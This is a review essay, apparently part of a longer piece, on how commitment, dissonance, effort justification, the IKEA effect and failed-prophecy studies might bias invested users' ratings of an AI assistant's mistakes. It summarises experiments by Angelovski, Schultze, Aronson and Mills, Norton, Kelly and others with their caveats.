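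### Rating the person you hired

A few studies asked people to rate an employee they had picked themselves. Angelovski, Brandts and Solà (2015) describe the first two in *Hiring and Escalation Bias in Subjective Performance Evaluations*.

In a classroom experiment published in 1982, Bazerman, Beekun and Schoorman asked students to play the vice president of a retail chain. Some promoted one of three fictitious candidates to store manager, while the others learned that a predecessor had made the promotion. All then saw figures suggesting that the new manager was doing badly. Students who had made the promotion recommended larger pay rises, saw more potential in the manager and forecast higher sales and profits. This is close to the case of an invested user who sees a failure, because both groups judged the same poor record. But the study didn't include a good record, so it can't show whether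 these students would have been just as generous about one. It also can't show whether they were too kind or the others too harsh.

In 1988, Schoorman studied how supervisors in a large public organisation rated their employees. He compared three groups: employees the supervisor had no part in hiring, employees the supervisor had helped to hire and wanted, and employees hired against the supervisor's wishes. Supervisors rated the wanted employees higher than the first group and the unwanted ones lower, though the second effect was weaker. These supervisors had worked with the people they rated, so the finding is more realistic than one about fictitious store managers. It is also harder to interpret, because a supervisor who is good at hiring will tend to want people who turn out well, and Schoorman had no independent measure of the employees' performance.

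Slaughter and Greguras (2008), in *Bias in performance ratings*, tested in a laboratory whether people overrate a candidate they chose and whether they underrate one they rejected. Their 210 participants chose between two candidates for a sales job. In a later session, each rated one salesperson, who was either the candidate they had chosen, the candidate they had rejected or a third person whose application they had never seen. The participants inflated their ratings of the person they had chosen but did not mark down the person they had rejected.

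Angelovski and colleagues added an outside standard, which the other studies lacked. In their experiment, students playing managers read six applicants' answers to a ten-question personality test and picked one to hire. Each manager also received one randomly selected applicant they had passed over and one employee who had been on the team from the start. The three employees read a short business case and answered two open questions about it in writing. The manager, who knew which employee had written which answers, graded each from 0 to 100. Three experts graded the same answers without knowing who had written them or how the writer had joined the team. Employees shared €36 in proportion to the manager's grades, so a biased grade reduced at least one employee's pay.

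The researchers varied the managers' situation. Some received a fixed €12. Others earned more if the experts thought well of their team's work, and others again had a fixed fee but did the written task themselves before grading. Subtracting the experts' average grades from the managers' gives the managers' excess generosity, in points:

| Managers' situation | Employee they hired | Employee they passed over | Employee already on the team |
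|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pay | +16.0 | +6.1 | +5.1 |
| Pay tied to the team's real performance | +5.2 | −2.2 | +8.9 |
| Did the task themselves first | +6.3 | +3.2 | +11.8 |

With fixed pay, managers were generous to everyone but gave the person they had hired about ten points more than the others, which agrees with Slaughter and Greguras's findings. In the other two situations, this extra generosity disappeared, and managers graded the person they had rejected more harshly than the existing team member. Angelovski and colleagues conclude that the bias had shifted from overrating the chosen employee to underrating the rejected one.

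That conclusion is less secure than the first. Each situation had only 30 managers. In the researchers' one-sided tests, chance alone would produce inflation as strong as they found about 2% of the time, and deflation as strong as in the other two cases 6% and 7% of the time. In every row, however, managers favoured the employee they had hired over the one they had passed over, by 9.9, 7.4 and 3.1 points. Angelovski and colleagues still found a bias in a fourth version, where managers earned more the closer their grades came to the experts'.

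People may overrate what they chose or underrate what they rejected, and the effect on an AI company's data depends on how it collects ratings. Overrating would raise the thumbs-up rate of a user's own assistant. Underrating a rejected rival would not change that rate, but side-by-side comparisons with that rival would reflect both biases.

The employees in the experiment also graded each other. When managers were on fixed pay, existing team members gave the person the manager had hired an average of 67 points and the person the manager had passed over 53, although the experts had given both 56. The existing members had chosen nobody, so they had no decision of their own to justify. Angelovski and colleagues suspect conformity. The members may also have taken the hiring as a recommendation, and people who expect good work see more of it in an ambiguous answer. Part of the managers' own bias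 could have the same source. If so, staff who had no say in their company's choice of assistant might still rate it generously because the boss selected it, and comparing choosers with non-choosers inside that company would miss the bias.

### Fair search, slanted judgement

People might protect a choice by avoiding bad news about it, or by reading the news and finding fault with it. A company could counter the avoidance by showing users their assistant's errors, but this would do much less to stop users from finding fault with what they read.

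For years the standard evidence for avoidance was a 1987 study by Conlon and Parks, in which people responsible for a failing project preferred information about its past to information about its prospects. Conlon and Parks interpreted this as a search for excuses. Schultze and colleagues noticed that the study had only 12 people in each condition, and that the most popular item was about why past projects had succeeded or failed, which anyone trying to make a good decision would want to know. They asked a separate group of students to rate the items, and the students found this one the most useful for deciding what to do next.

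They then looked for avoidance in three experiments of their own and found none. In the second, they tried hard to provoke it by telling students who had chosen the failing division that their photograph would appear at a scientific conference beside an account of their decisions. Every student could read up to six of twelve expert reports, half recommending further investment and half advising against it. Students chose almost equal numbers of each, whether or not they had made the original decision.

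The slant appeared in how students judged the reports. In the third experiment by Schultze and colleagues, 164 students picked four reports, read them and scored each from 0 to 10 for credibility, relevance and the author's expertise. Compared with neutral readers who had no investment to decide on, students who had chosen the failing division tilted their scores by 0.40 points in favour of reports that supported more funding, while those who had inherited it showed no tilt.

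A fourth experiment gave 204 students the same mix of reports and found a similar gap of 0.48 points, but this time most of it came from the students who had inherited the division, who leaned towards withdrawal. Those who had chosen it were close to neutral. The researchers point out that their neutral readers had slightly preferred the negative reports, and that allowing for this brings the results into line with the earlier ones. The two experiments provide stronger evidence of a gap between the groups than of which group was biased.

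In both experiments, this gap in judgement accounted for roughly a third of the extra money that responsible students invested. The fourth experiment included well-argued and poorly argued reports to check that the reports influenced decisions. One of the weak reports based its forecast on the dollar's supposed dependence on the Argentine peso. Compared with weak arguments against investing, strong ones reduced investment by about €2.0 million among students who had inherited the division and by about €1.7 million among those who had chosen it. That difference is small enough to be due to chance. Students who had chosen the division rated good news a little more favourably, but they could still tell strong criticism from weak and act on it.

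### From a failing division to a wrong answer

Suppose the company shows the freelance programmer that her assistant was wrong about daylight-saving time, and links to the library's documentation. The findings of Schultze and colleagues suggest that she will read it, but more critically than a new user would. She may wonder whether the page describes an older version, or whether her question was clear. Schultze and colleagues cite Edwards and Smith's earlier explanation that unwelcome information attracts more attention, and that people who look harder at something find more wrong with it.

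Any such effect would probably be modest. In the experiments it was less than half a point on an eleven-point scale, so a convincing correction should still lower the user's rating. The effect should also depend on how debatable the failure is. Schultze and colleagues note that people escalate less when they get unambiguous evidence of failure, and a client's reminders arriving an hour late is fairly unambiguous. A fond user can much more easily excuse bad career advice, or a research summary that leaves out the most important study. A company testing for the bias should therefore include these more debatable failures, even though they are harder to verify independently.

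Experience may not protect users from this bias. Among the managers who did the written task before grading, those who wrote better answers showed more bias. Angelovski and colleagues suggest that people who do well become more confident in their earlier choices. With only 30 managers, this is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to assume that expert users give the most accurate ratings.

Users may also be less biased than managers, because a manager's reputation may depend on a hiring decision, while a thumbs-down is private. It is unclear how much this reduces the bias, since the students in these experiments escalated with little reputation at stake. The threat of a photograph at a conference did not obviously increase escalation. Students who faced it gave their failing division €1.4 million more than the comparison group did, while the difference was €2.8 million in the next experiment,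 which did not include the threat.

Switching is also much easier for most users than for Staw's imaginary managers, who had put $10 million and five years into a division. Someone unhappy with a chatbot can open a rival in another tab, so she has less need to persuade herself that the first one is good. This applies less to the programmer, who would have to rebuild eight months of instructions and connections.

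The biggest difference is that participants in these studies make one important choice and then judge the thing they chose, whereas the programmer chose an assistant but gives thumbs ratings to its individual answers. She can mark one down without admitting that the subscription was a mistake. She will also rate hundreds of answers over the months, and may see the same mistake often enough to stop excusing it. The laboratory studies stop after a single round of bad news, so they can't show whether her leniency would grow or fade as failures repeat.

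## Dissonance and effort experiments

Staw based his explanation of escalation on the theory of cognitive dissonance, which the psychologist Leon Festinger published in 1957. Festinger held that people feel discomfort when their beliefs conflict or when they act against a belief, and that they relieve it by changing one of those beliefs.

For the freelance programmer whose assistant was wrong about daylight-saving time, the theory predicts a chain of events:

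1. She has freely put eight months of work into the assistant.
2. She learns that it gave her a wrong answer.
3. She feels uncomfortable, because a sensible person would not put so much work into a poor product.
4. She relieves the discomfort by deciding that the mistake was minor or that the assistant is better than it looks.
5. She gives the answer a kinder rating.

The chain can fail at several points. She might feel no conflict, because one wrong answer in eight months is weak evidence against the assistant. Or she might feel conflict but relieve it in another way, such as by telling herself the setup was no trouble, blaming her own question, or admitting that she chose badly. The classic experiments each test only part of the chain.

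### Arguing for something you don't believe

The most common test of dissonance theory, called induced compliance, gets people to act against their beliefs. In *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, Festinger and Carlsmith (1959) had students do a boring task, then offered them either $1 or $20 to tell someone else that it was enjoyable. The $1 group later rated the task more favourably than both the $20 group and students who had not described it to anyone. The usual explanation is that $1, unlike $20, was not a good enough reason to lie, so the $1 group eased the conflict between what they said and what they believed by deciding that the task had been fairly enjoyable. The experiment tests whether such conflict makes people rate something poor more favourably, but the students had invested little in the task.

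Later researchers usually varied choice instead of money. They asked students to write in favour of a policy the students opposed, and reminded only some of them that they could refuse. Students who felt free to refuse would have no excuse for what they wrote, so they should change their opinions more. Two meta-analyses estimated the effect of induced compliance at 0.51 and 0.81 standard deviations.

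Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, tested this with 4,898 students at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. They based their design on a 1983 experiment that had found an effect of 2.4 standard deviations with only ten people in each group. In most laboratories the unpopular policy was a rise in tuition fees. One group wrote arguments for the rise after the experimenter reminded them that this was voluntary. Another group wrote the same arguments on instruction. A third group, who also heard that they could refuse, suggested other topics for the university to investigate. After exclusions, 3,822 students remained, with these average answers:

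| | Felt free to decline (1–9) | Support for the policy afterwards (1–9) | Felt conflicted while writing (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for the policy, reminded of choice | 6.50 | 2.60 | 2.61 |
| Argued for the policy on instruction | 4.44 | 2.66 | 2.66 |
| Wrote about other topics, reminded of choice | 6.91 | 2.14 | 1.89 |

The reminder made students feel much freer to decline, but it didn't change their opinions. Arguing for the policy did increase support for it. Students who argued for it after the reminder supported it about half a point more than those who wrote about something else (0.26 standard deviations), although on average they remained firmly against it.

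Students who argued for the policy also felt more conflicted, as the theory predicts. But their discomfort did not explain their change of opinion. Among those who had been free to refuse, the most uncomfortable students supported the policy least. Vaidis and colleagues caution that they did not design the study to test whether discomfort causes the change. They also discuss a simpler explanation, self-persuasion, in which students who spend several minutes thinking of reasons for a policy find some of them convincing.

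Self-persuasion could bias AI users even if dissonance does not. A user who writes a glowing recommendation of an assistant may talk herself into a higher opinion of it, whether she volunteered or her employer told her to write it. A lack of self-persuasion might also explain why Białek and colleagues found no escalation, since they left out the written justification used in Staw's experiment.

### The argument over the replication

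Some critics argued that Vaidis and colleagues had left all the students feeling at least partly free. Students who were told to write the essay rated their freedom near the middle of the scale, so they may have felt dissonance too. In *From the illusion of choice to actual control*, Pauer, Linne and Erb (2024) reanalysed the data by how free each student had felt, regardless of group. Among students who argued for the policy, only those who reported high freedom of choice changed their opinions to match what they had written.

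In a response from members of the replication team, *When Replication Fails*, Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) point out that nine earlier studies had reported even more perceived freedom in their low-choice groups, and that researchers had still interpreted the results as support for the theory. They also note that the correlation found in the reanalysis could have another cause. Students with strong opinions may have felt less free to write against them and also been less likely to change them.

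Other critics suggested that pandemic precautions or a short unrelated task at the start had disrupted the effect. Sleegers and colleagues reply that people are almost always doing something beforehand, so an effect that a brief task can eliminate would seldom appear in real life. This matters especially for thumbs ratings, which people usually give in the middle of other work.

The older evidence is also weaker than the number of studies suggests. Sleegers and colleagues examined 104 earlier experiments of this type and found a median of 13.5 people per group. None had the roughly 86 people per group needed for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of average size for social psychology.

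Sleegers and colleagues agree that one failed replication does not disprove dissonance theory. The failure does weaken the claim that people justify their actions mainly when they choose them freely. That claim implies that a user who picked her own assistant should be more biased than one whose employer picked it, but the largest experiment gives no reason to expect this difference.

### Working hard to join a dull group

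Effort justification is closer to the programmer's situation because it starts with a real investment. For *The Effect of Severity of Initiation on Liking for a Group* (1959), Aronson and Mills recruited 63 college women for a discussion group on the psychology of sex and randomly split them into thirds. One third took a severe entry test, reading twelve obscene words and two vivid sexual passages aloud to the experimenter. Another third read five milder words, and the rest joined without a test.

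Each woman then listened through headphones to what she thought was a live discussion among the other members. It was actually a recording, which Aronson and Mills had made as dull as they could. The speakers mumbled about the sexual behaviour of animals, contradicted themselves and left sentences unfinished. The women rated the discussion and the speakers on 17 scales from 0 to 15. Their ratings averaged 11.5 after the severe test, 10.1 after the mild one and 9.8 without a test.

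This experiment covers more of the chain than induced compliance does, because the women made an investment, were disappointed and judged the result more kindly than others did. However, Aronson and Mills did not measure discomfort. Everyone also heard the same bad recording, so the experiment cannot show whether the women who took the severe test were less sensitive to failure or were more lenient in general and would have been just as generous about an excellent discussion.

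Compared with the mild test, the severe test raised ratings of the discussion by about 1.8 points per scale, but ratings of the speakers by only about 1.0. Aronson and Mills suggest that the women had less need to excuse the speakers, because the discussion was what disappointed them. If so, the bias was concentrated on the failure. But Aronson and Mills also suggest that women in the other groups may have been polite about the speakers, which would have narrowed the gap in speaker ratings.

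The mild test had almost no effect, and Aronson and Mills conclude that an initiation must be unpleasant enough to count as an investment. If that applies to software, a few minutes filling in a profile will not bias anyone, but the programmer's months of setup might.

In *The effects of severity of initiation on liking for a group*, Gerard and Mathewson (1966) tried to rule out other explanations, such as the possibility that the sexual material had made the discussion more exciting. They used electric shocks instead, and presented the shocks to some women as an entry test and to others as unrelated to the group. Stronger shocks increased liking for the group among women who had endured them to join. This suggests that people value something more when they have suffered to get it, and that suffering alone isn't enough.

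In *What does being initiated severely into a group do?*, Kamau (2013) repeated the original experiment with 70 people and gave about half of them a reward for completing the initiation. The effect of severity depended on whether people received the reward. Under dissonance theory, a reward gives people another reason for their effort, so a programmer whose client pays her to configure an assistant would have less to justify than one who does it unpaid on weekends.

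### The IKEA effect

People can also overvalue things they have built. Norton, Mochon and Ariely (2012) named this tendency in *The IKEA Effect*. They gave 52 students a plain storage box, either assembled or in pieces with instructions, and asked how much they would pay to keep it. Students who built the box bid an average of $0.78, compared with $0.48 from those who only inspected one. The builders also liked it more, rating it 3.8 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.5. All the boxes were identical, so the builders were not paying for a design that suited them better.

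In a second experiment, people folded an origami frog or crane and bid an average of 23 cents for their own work. Other people bid 5 cents for the same pieces and 27 cents for pieces by experienced folders. Another fourteen students bid 19 cents for their own cranes and predicted that a typical student would bid 21 cents. These students seem to have overestimated the quality of their cranes as well as grown fond of them. A company that treats ratings as evidence of quality would make the same mistake.

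Norton and colleagues then asked whether the work had to succeed. They had 118 students, working in pairs, bid on their own small Lego set and their partner's:

| What the students did | Bid for own set | Bid for partner's set |
|---|---|---|
| Received the set assembled | $0.32 | $0.26 |
| Assembled the set | $0.84 | $0.42 |
| Assembled the set and took it apart | $0.43 | $0.29 |

Only students whose finished set was still intact bid significantly more for their own. In a final experiment with 39 students, those who completed a storage box bid $1.46 for it, while those who had to stop two steps before the end bid $0.59, even though they had the remaining parts and could have finished quickly at home.

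This makes it harder to predict how effort will affect a user's rating of a failure. The women in Aronson and Mills's experiment all succeeded in joining the group, as Norton and colleagues point out, and only then found it dull. The programmer has likewise finished her setup, so she may value the assistant more and excuse its mistakes. But someone who spends an evening writing prompts and never gets a working script is more like the student with the unfinished box, and may feel no fondness for the assistant.

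The effect could also make users harsher toward the model. The programmer built a set of instructions and connections, while the company built the model. If she overvalues her own instructions, she will be quicker to blame the model than to suspect them when an answer is wrong.

Researchers disagree about how much the amount of work matters. In *When and how does labour lead to love?*, Marsh, Kanngiesser and Hood found that the IKEA effect emerges at about age five, as children develop a concept of themselves. The children did not value their creations more when they had put more effort into them. The effect may instead arise because making something gives people a sense of owning it. If ownership matters more than effort, the hours users spend on setup would be a poor measure of their bias.

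People also often value something less because it takes effort. Inzlicht, Shenhav and Olivola (2018) call this effort discounting, the opposite of effort justification. AI users can experience both, because a bad answer usually creates work. An evening of rewriting prompts adds to the programmer's investment, but it is also extra work caused by the assistant's bad answers.

The experiments by Norton and colleagues were small, and neither the IKEA effect nor effort justification appears to have been tested on the scale of the induced-compliance replication. Still, the researchers in these experiments randomly chose who did the work, so prior liking can't easily explain the results.

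### When liking comes first

Prior liking is a serious problem for another classic test of dissonance, the free-choice paradigm, which Jack Brehm introduced in 1956. People rate a set of products, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate them again. The chosen product's rating tends to rise and the rejected one's tends to fall. The traditional explanation is that choosing creates dissonance, because the chosen product has faults and the rejected one has merits. People then reduce the dissonance by valuing the chosen product more and the rejected one less. If that is correct, simply picking one assistant over another would inflate the ratings of the one picked.

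Chen and Risen (2010), in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences*, showed that the same pattern could appear even if choosing did not change people's preferences, because ratings are imprecise. Suppose a woman's true liking is 6 for a mug and 5 for a lamp, but she first rates both 5.5. When she has to choose, she will probably take the mug, because she likes it more. Her next ratings will tend to be closer to 6 and 5, so the gap will seem to have grown even though her liking for each item has stayed the same.

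Chen and Risen tested this by having some people rate every product twice before choosing. The ratings of the products they later chose and those they rejected also moved apart, which the choice couldn't have caused. Later researchers corrected for this problem and still found some effect. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman combined such experiments in a 2021 meta-analysis and concluded that choices change preferences as well as reveal them.

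Loyal users may have invested in an assistant because they already liked it, so their loyalty doesn't show that investing made them like it more. Aronson and Mills made the same point about clubs. Only people who are keen to join will put up with a harsh initiation, so members of demanding clubs should be keener on average even if the initiation has no effect on them.

Comparing subscribers' ratings with other users' ratings can be misleading. Suppose 1,000 people try an assistant, and the half it suits well rate its answers 4.5 out of 5 on average, while the half it suits less well rate them 3.5. If 60% of the satisfied half and 20% of the others buy a subscription, subscribers' ratings will average 4.25 and everyone else's 3.83. Subscribers will look more generous by 0.42 points, even though paying changed nobody's judgement and every rating was honest.

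A company could use Chen and Risen's method and check how subscribers rated the assistant before they subscribed. If they already rated it this generously, subscribing didn't cause the generosity. A rise after subscribing would be better evidence of commitment bias, though people may also subscribe just as they find a use that the assistant handles well.

### Effort in work with AI

People usually turn to AI to save effort, so using it may weaken effort justification. In *Made in the Image of the Creator?*, Carson, Hanel and Van Tilburg (2026) ran three experiments with 651 regular AI users in total. Each person recalled one creative work they had made alone and one made with AI, then answered questions about both.

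In the British sample of 250 people, the AI-assisted works scored lower for effort (3.9 versus 5.4 on a seven-point scale) and quality (4.9 versus 5.4). The difference in quality disappeared when Carson and colleagues controlled for perceived effort, but the AI-assisted works still felt less authentic, and their creators still saw less of their own love in them.

The result fits the idea that people value work less when they put less effort into it. If it holds more widely, an assistant that does nearly everything itself would benefit less from its users' pride than one that makes them work. But the participants chose when to use AI, and may have used it for projects they cared about less. They may also have put more effort into projects that were going well. Nobody else judged the works, so the unassisted ones may really have been better. The participants also rated their own creations rather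 than the AI's answers.

Carson and colleagues also tried to change how much love people saw in their unassisted work. They asked some participants to describe the parts they had felt passionate about and others to describe the parts they had not. The scores hardly differed, at 6.0 and 5.6, and the gap could have been due to chance. A short writing exercise may also be too weak to create or remove attachment to an AI model.

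Seeing someone else's effort could also affect people's judgments. *Struggle Premium* (Sultana, Islam and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 70 people, most of them students, about evidence of work such as videos of an artist's process. About 73% said they would pay more for human-made work. The researchers report that signs of effort also improved opinions of AI-generated work, but they present only descriptive statistics and did not randomly vary what people saw. The idea deserves a better test, because users might rate an agent more highly for displaying a long list of completed steps, even when its final answer is wrong.

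The closest work on users' own effort is *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025), which describes experiments that encouraged people to write longer prompts by making prompts slower and more laborious to submit. People found this more demanding but felt the resulting text was more their own. In a second experiment, AI-generated suggestions helped people write even longer prompts without increasing that feeling, so thought and effort may matter more than length.

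Personalisation may have the opposite effect. *AI Personalization Paradox* (2026) reports that personalised AI undermined writers' sense of ownership. The programmer's hours of work might therefore make the assistant's answers feel more like hers, while its imitation of her style makes them feel less so. Feeling ownership of an answer is also different from rating it more kindly, and neither study shows that people who feel more ownership overlook more mistakes.

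Nobody appears to have randomly assigned people to do more or less setup or prompting and then measured how they rated flawed answers. In a fairly simple experiment, half the participants could spend an hour writing instructions for an assistant while the others received one ready to use. Both groups would then rate the same set of correct and incorrect answers. Otherwise, better instructions would produce better answers, which would deserve higher ratings.

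The ratings would show whether effort causes leniency or reduces failure sensitivity. Effort might instead make people harsher about wrong answers, because they worked hard and expected more. A third group, who had to stop before finishing the setup, would show whether effort affects ratings only when people complete the task, as it did with the storage boxes.

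## Religious groups, fans and loyal customers after a failure

Most experiments on escalation and effort stop after one disappointment, and few participants had much at stake. Other researchers have studied people who had given up jobs for a belief, supported a team for years or bought from the same company many times. These people had real and often large investments, but the researchers did not assign these investments at random and usually could not control what failed or who stayed afterwards.

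### The flood that did not come

The most famous of these studies is *When Prophecy Fails*, which Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter published in 1956, a year before Festinger set out dissonance theory in full. It describes a small group around Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who believed she received messages from extraterrestrials. According to the messages, a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954, and flying saucers would rescue her followers the day before. The psychologists and several paid observers posed as believers to join the group.

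According to the book, the group made little effort to win recruits before the date. When no saucer came, Martin received a new message early on 21 December, saying the group had spread so much light that the flood had been cancelled. Members who had been turning reporters away now called the newspapers themselves. Festinger and his co-authors concluded that the believers had given up too much to admit a mistake, and were trying to ease their discomfort by persuading other people.

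*When Prophecy Fails* predicts that believers will become more fervent after a failed prediction only if five conditions are met, which Balch, Farnsworth and Wilkins (1983) list in *When The Bombs Drop*. People must hold the belief with deep conviction, have acted on it in ways that are hard to undo, and have the support of fellow believers. The prediction must also be specific enough to fail, and the evidence that it has failed must be undeniable. Few users of an AI assistant meet all these conditions, since one wrong answer doesn't refute the belief that the assistant is useful.

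### What the archive showed

Seventy years later, Festinger's unsealed papers contradicted much of the story. Kelly (2025), in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, compared the book with the researchers' notes and with UFO magazines of the time.

The group had been recruiting for months. In April and May 1954, Martin recorded messages telling her to spread the news. Charles Laughead, a physician and one of her two most important followers, sent her prophecy to more than fifty editors and publishers. The book says apparently none of them printed it, but Kelly found it in the September issue of a magazine called *Roundhouse*. Before the flood date, Festinger and Schachter themselves described Laughead and others working on five visiting teenagers in "a vigorous attempt to sell those kids".

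Belief in the prophecy also faded quickly. In 1955, before the book came out, Martin told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected a saucer to pick her up physically. Laughead suggested that perhaps their spirits had been lifted instead. Martin went on channelling messages for decades under another name and attracted new followers, who compiled her teachings in 24 volumes. The volumes contain no defence of the flood prediction or the message that cancelled it.

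The researchers also influenced what they were studying. The group treated Riecken as a spiritual authority and called him Brother Henry. On the night of the failure, he mocked Martin's first explanation and walked out. Laughead followed him. Riecken said he had doubts and asked Laughead for help. Laughead described everything he had lost and said, "I can't afford to doubt. I have to believe". Riecken then went back inside and announced that his doubts were gone. Martin brightened and wrote the message about the light. Another observer invented a dream in which a luminous man rescued her from a flood, and Martin took her arrival as independent confirmation of the prophecy.

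Laughead's speech is a vivid statement of commitment bias, since he gives his sacrifices as the reason he must believe. But he was comforting Riecken, whom he revered and who had just begged him for reassurance, so nobody can know what he would have said if Riecken had not been there.

### Has Kelly gone too far?

Some readers think Kelly overstates his case. The historian Aaron Gulyas told The Debrief, in *Alarm Bells Went Off*, that the focus on recruiting was rather narrow, and that Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFO belief despite the failure. Kelly argues in the paper that general belief in UFOs doesn't count, because it was common in their circles and didn't depend on Martin's prediction. He also found no record of either Laughead formally recanting.

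In *Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, an online discussion of the paper, one commenter accepts that the researchers interfered more than they admitted, but sees little evidence for Kelly's allegation that they knew their central claims were false. The commenter adds that if Kelly is right, Festinger and his colleagues are a good example of their own theory, since their prediction failed and they then sought converts to it.

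Defenders of dissonance theory say it never depended on this one group. *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026), a column co-written by Cindy Harmon-Jones, argues that the theory did not predict that belief would always intensify or that it would last. It cites a controlled 1975 study in which Christians read an article claiming that Jesus was not the son of God. Those who believed the article was genuine later expressed stronger faith in his divinity.

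Kelly's evidence is strongest on the recruiting and the interference, because it comes from the researchers' own notes. It is weaker on what members privately believed later, since people can stop mentioning an embarrassing prediction without deciding it was wrong. The group also broke up under outside pressure. Martin fled Chicago because she feared being sent to a mental hospital, and a court took charge of the Laugheads' youngest daughter. Still, researchers made up about a third of the group and one of them prompted the key events, so the case can't show how believers behave when left alone.

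The leaders seem to have dropped the failed prediction but kept the wider belief. A user could likewise mark down a wrong answer and still like the assistant as much as before.

### Waiting for the bombs

Balch and colleagues observed a comparable failure more closely. Leland Jensen, a chiropractor in Missoula, Montana, led a small sect that had split from the Baha'i faith. He announced that nuclear war would begin at 5:55 p.m. on 29 April 1980. About 150 people in four states planned to enter fallout shelters, and some had run up large debts to build them. The researchers joined the group openly about a month beforehand and waited in the shelters with the members.

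The researchers judged that the sect met all five conditions in *When Prophecy Fails*, yet conviction fell and recruiting almost stopped. About 80 people attended the communal meal on the eve of the predicted war, 36 came to the next one on 16 May, and 11 came to one in late September. Jensen urged his followers to hand out his new book, but no one took a copy. Six months later, nearly every member in Missoula still professed belief in him, but almost all the believers in the other three states had left the sect.

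Balch and colleagues attribute the difference to people's circumstances when the failure happened. Martin's followers were mostly in one house, heard an explanation within hours and then had to face reporters together. Jensen's followers were scattered, and he was slow to explain himself. The researchers suggest that people who must account for a failure in front of sceptics tend to act like believers, and may recommit themselves by doing so. An AI user who has to defend the assistant on a forum, or to colleagues she persuaded to buy it, is in a position more like that of Martin's followers than a user who sees a bad answer alone at her desk.

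Members also concealed their reactions. Some took months to admit how badly the failure had shaken them, and some who had seemed firm believers now said they had always been sceptical. Their later recollections often didn't match what the researchers had seen. A company that surveys its keenest users about past failures could therefore get answers wrong in either direction. A rating recorded at the time of the failure would be better evidence.

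The sect also shows what happens when failures repeat, which the laboratory experiments could not show. *Fifteen Years of Failed Prophecy* (Balch, Domitrovich and colleagues, 1997) followed it through twenty failed dates. Jensen and his deputy, Neal Chase, behaved much as dissonance theory predicts. They made strident public forecasts, explained away each failure and sent out more press releases. After many misses, Chase claimed "a 100 percent track record".

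Most ordinary members reacted differently. They habitually discounted each prediction in advance and explained it away afterwards, which let them carry on with their lives while staying loyal to Jensen. They no longer built shelters, so they had less to lose when a predicted date passed.

A long-term user could come to treat an assistant's mistakes in the same way. If she no longer trusts it with dates and checks every one herself, a wrong date won't surprise or harm her, and she may not bother to mark it down. She would know the assistant's weakness better than a new user does, but the company would receive no signal that the answer was wrong. This possible cause of missing thumbs-downs has little to do with dissonance, and its effect should grow as users gain experience.

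### Only the survivors can be interviewed

Many scholars of religion came to believe that groups usually survive a failed prophecy. Lorne Dawson's 1999 review, which covered seventeen further studies, warned against relying too much on Martin's group but concluded that Festinger and his colleagues "were right to predict that many groups will survive". An influential 1985 review by Gordon Melton had argued that failed prophecies tend to strengthen religious groups.

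Kelly (2023) argues in *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* that the most common outcome of a failed prophecy is the end of the group. He thinks the literature suffers from survivorship bias, because groups that still exist are far easier to find and study than groups that fell apart within weeks. He also disputes reported cases of survival. Of Melton's five examples, he says that two groups disintegrated at once, another lost many of its members, and nobody can verify what happened to a fourth. Dawson counted a Canadian group as a survivor even though it was already defunct according to his own source.

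This is a stronger challenge than the debunking of one famous book, but it doesn't give a reliable survival rate. If the vanished groups left few records, no one knows how many there were. Both sides also count groups, and a group can collapse over a quarrel or unpaid rent while its former members go on believing. Whether a group survived also depends on the definition of survival. Jensen's sect lasted for years and recruited new people, but it lost most of its believers outside Montana after the first failure.

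Jehovah's Witnesses are the usual example of a movement that survived failed predictions. Some sold their houses to pay for extra preaching before 1975, when many expected the present world order to end. Kelly cites studies by Zygmunt (1970) and Singelenberg (1989) that found disappointed expectations reduced the Witnesses' recruiting, so greater zeal after failure does not explain the movement's survival.

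Chryssides (2010), in *How Prophecy Succeeds*, questions whether Jehovah's Witnesses belong in this literature. He accepts that some of their expectations failed, but attributes most of their changes of date to revised readings of biblical chronology. He argues that they use prophecy mainly to discern a divine plan in history, so a missed date undermines their beliefs less than an outsider might think. In Kelly's comparison of groups, those that base a prediction on a widely accepted authority, such as the Bible, fare better than those that rely on a leader's private revelations, perhaps because members can blame the interpretation and keep trusting the authority.

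Survivorship bias also occurs within groups. Suppose a failure leaves 30 of 100 believers as firm as ever and shakes the other 70, of whom 60 leave. A researcher who interviews the remaining 40 will find that 75% are firm, compared with 30% of the original group. The interviews would suggest remarkable loyalty even if nobody had rationalised the failure. A company would get a similarly skewed result if it asked only its two-year subscribers how they felt about an outage in their first month. It would need to include everyone who was a subscriber during the outage, even those who later cancelled.

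### Two views of a football match

Sports fans offer something that believers in a prophecy do not, which is a record of the event that both sides can watch. In *They Saw a Game* (1954), Albert Hastorf and Hadley Cantril studied a rough American football match between Princeton and Dartmouth. Princeton's star player left with a broken nose, and a Dartmouth player later broke a leg. The researchers showed the same film to students at both universities and asked them to note every infringement of the rules. The average counts were:

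| | Fouls by Dartmouth | Fouls by Princeton |
|---|---|---|
| Dartmouth students | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| Princeton students | 9.8 | 4.2 |

The students agreed about Princeton's play, but the Princeton students counted more than twice as many fouls by Dartmouth as the Dartmouth students did. One Dartmouth alumnus who received a copy of the film saw so few of the fouls he had heard about that he assumed someone had cut them out, and asked for the missing part.

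Princeton students counted as many Princeton fouls as Dartmouth students did, so the table does not prove that fans overlook their own side's faults. The Dartmouth students may have missed fouls by their own team, or the Princeton students, angry about their star's injury, may have seen Dartmouth fouls that weren't there. The officials had penalised Dartmouth 70 yards and Princeton 25, which is closer to the Princeton students' counts, but officials make mistakes too, and the study had no neutral viewers.

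The result is still relevant to AI ratings because the students were counting fouls, not deciding how much to forgive. If loyalty affects what people notice, a company can't solve the problem by asking users to rate more honestly, and would have to point out the possible error before they rate.

### Committed customers argue back

Customers resemble AI users more than believers or fans do, since they have paid for a product and can judge how well it works. In 2000, Rohini Ahluwalia, Robert Burnkrant and Rao Unnava published *Consumer Response to Negative Publicity*, which describes experiments in which people read good or bad news about a brand. Readers with little commitment to the brand gave more weight to bad news than to good. Committed readers argued against the bad news and found the good news more informative, so bad news changed their attitudes less.

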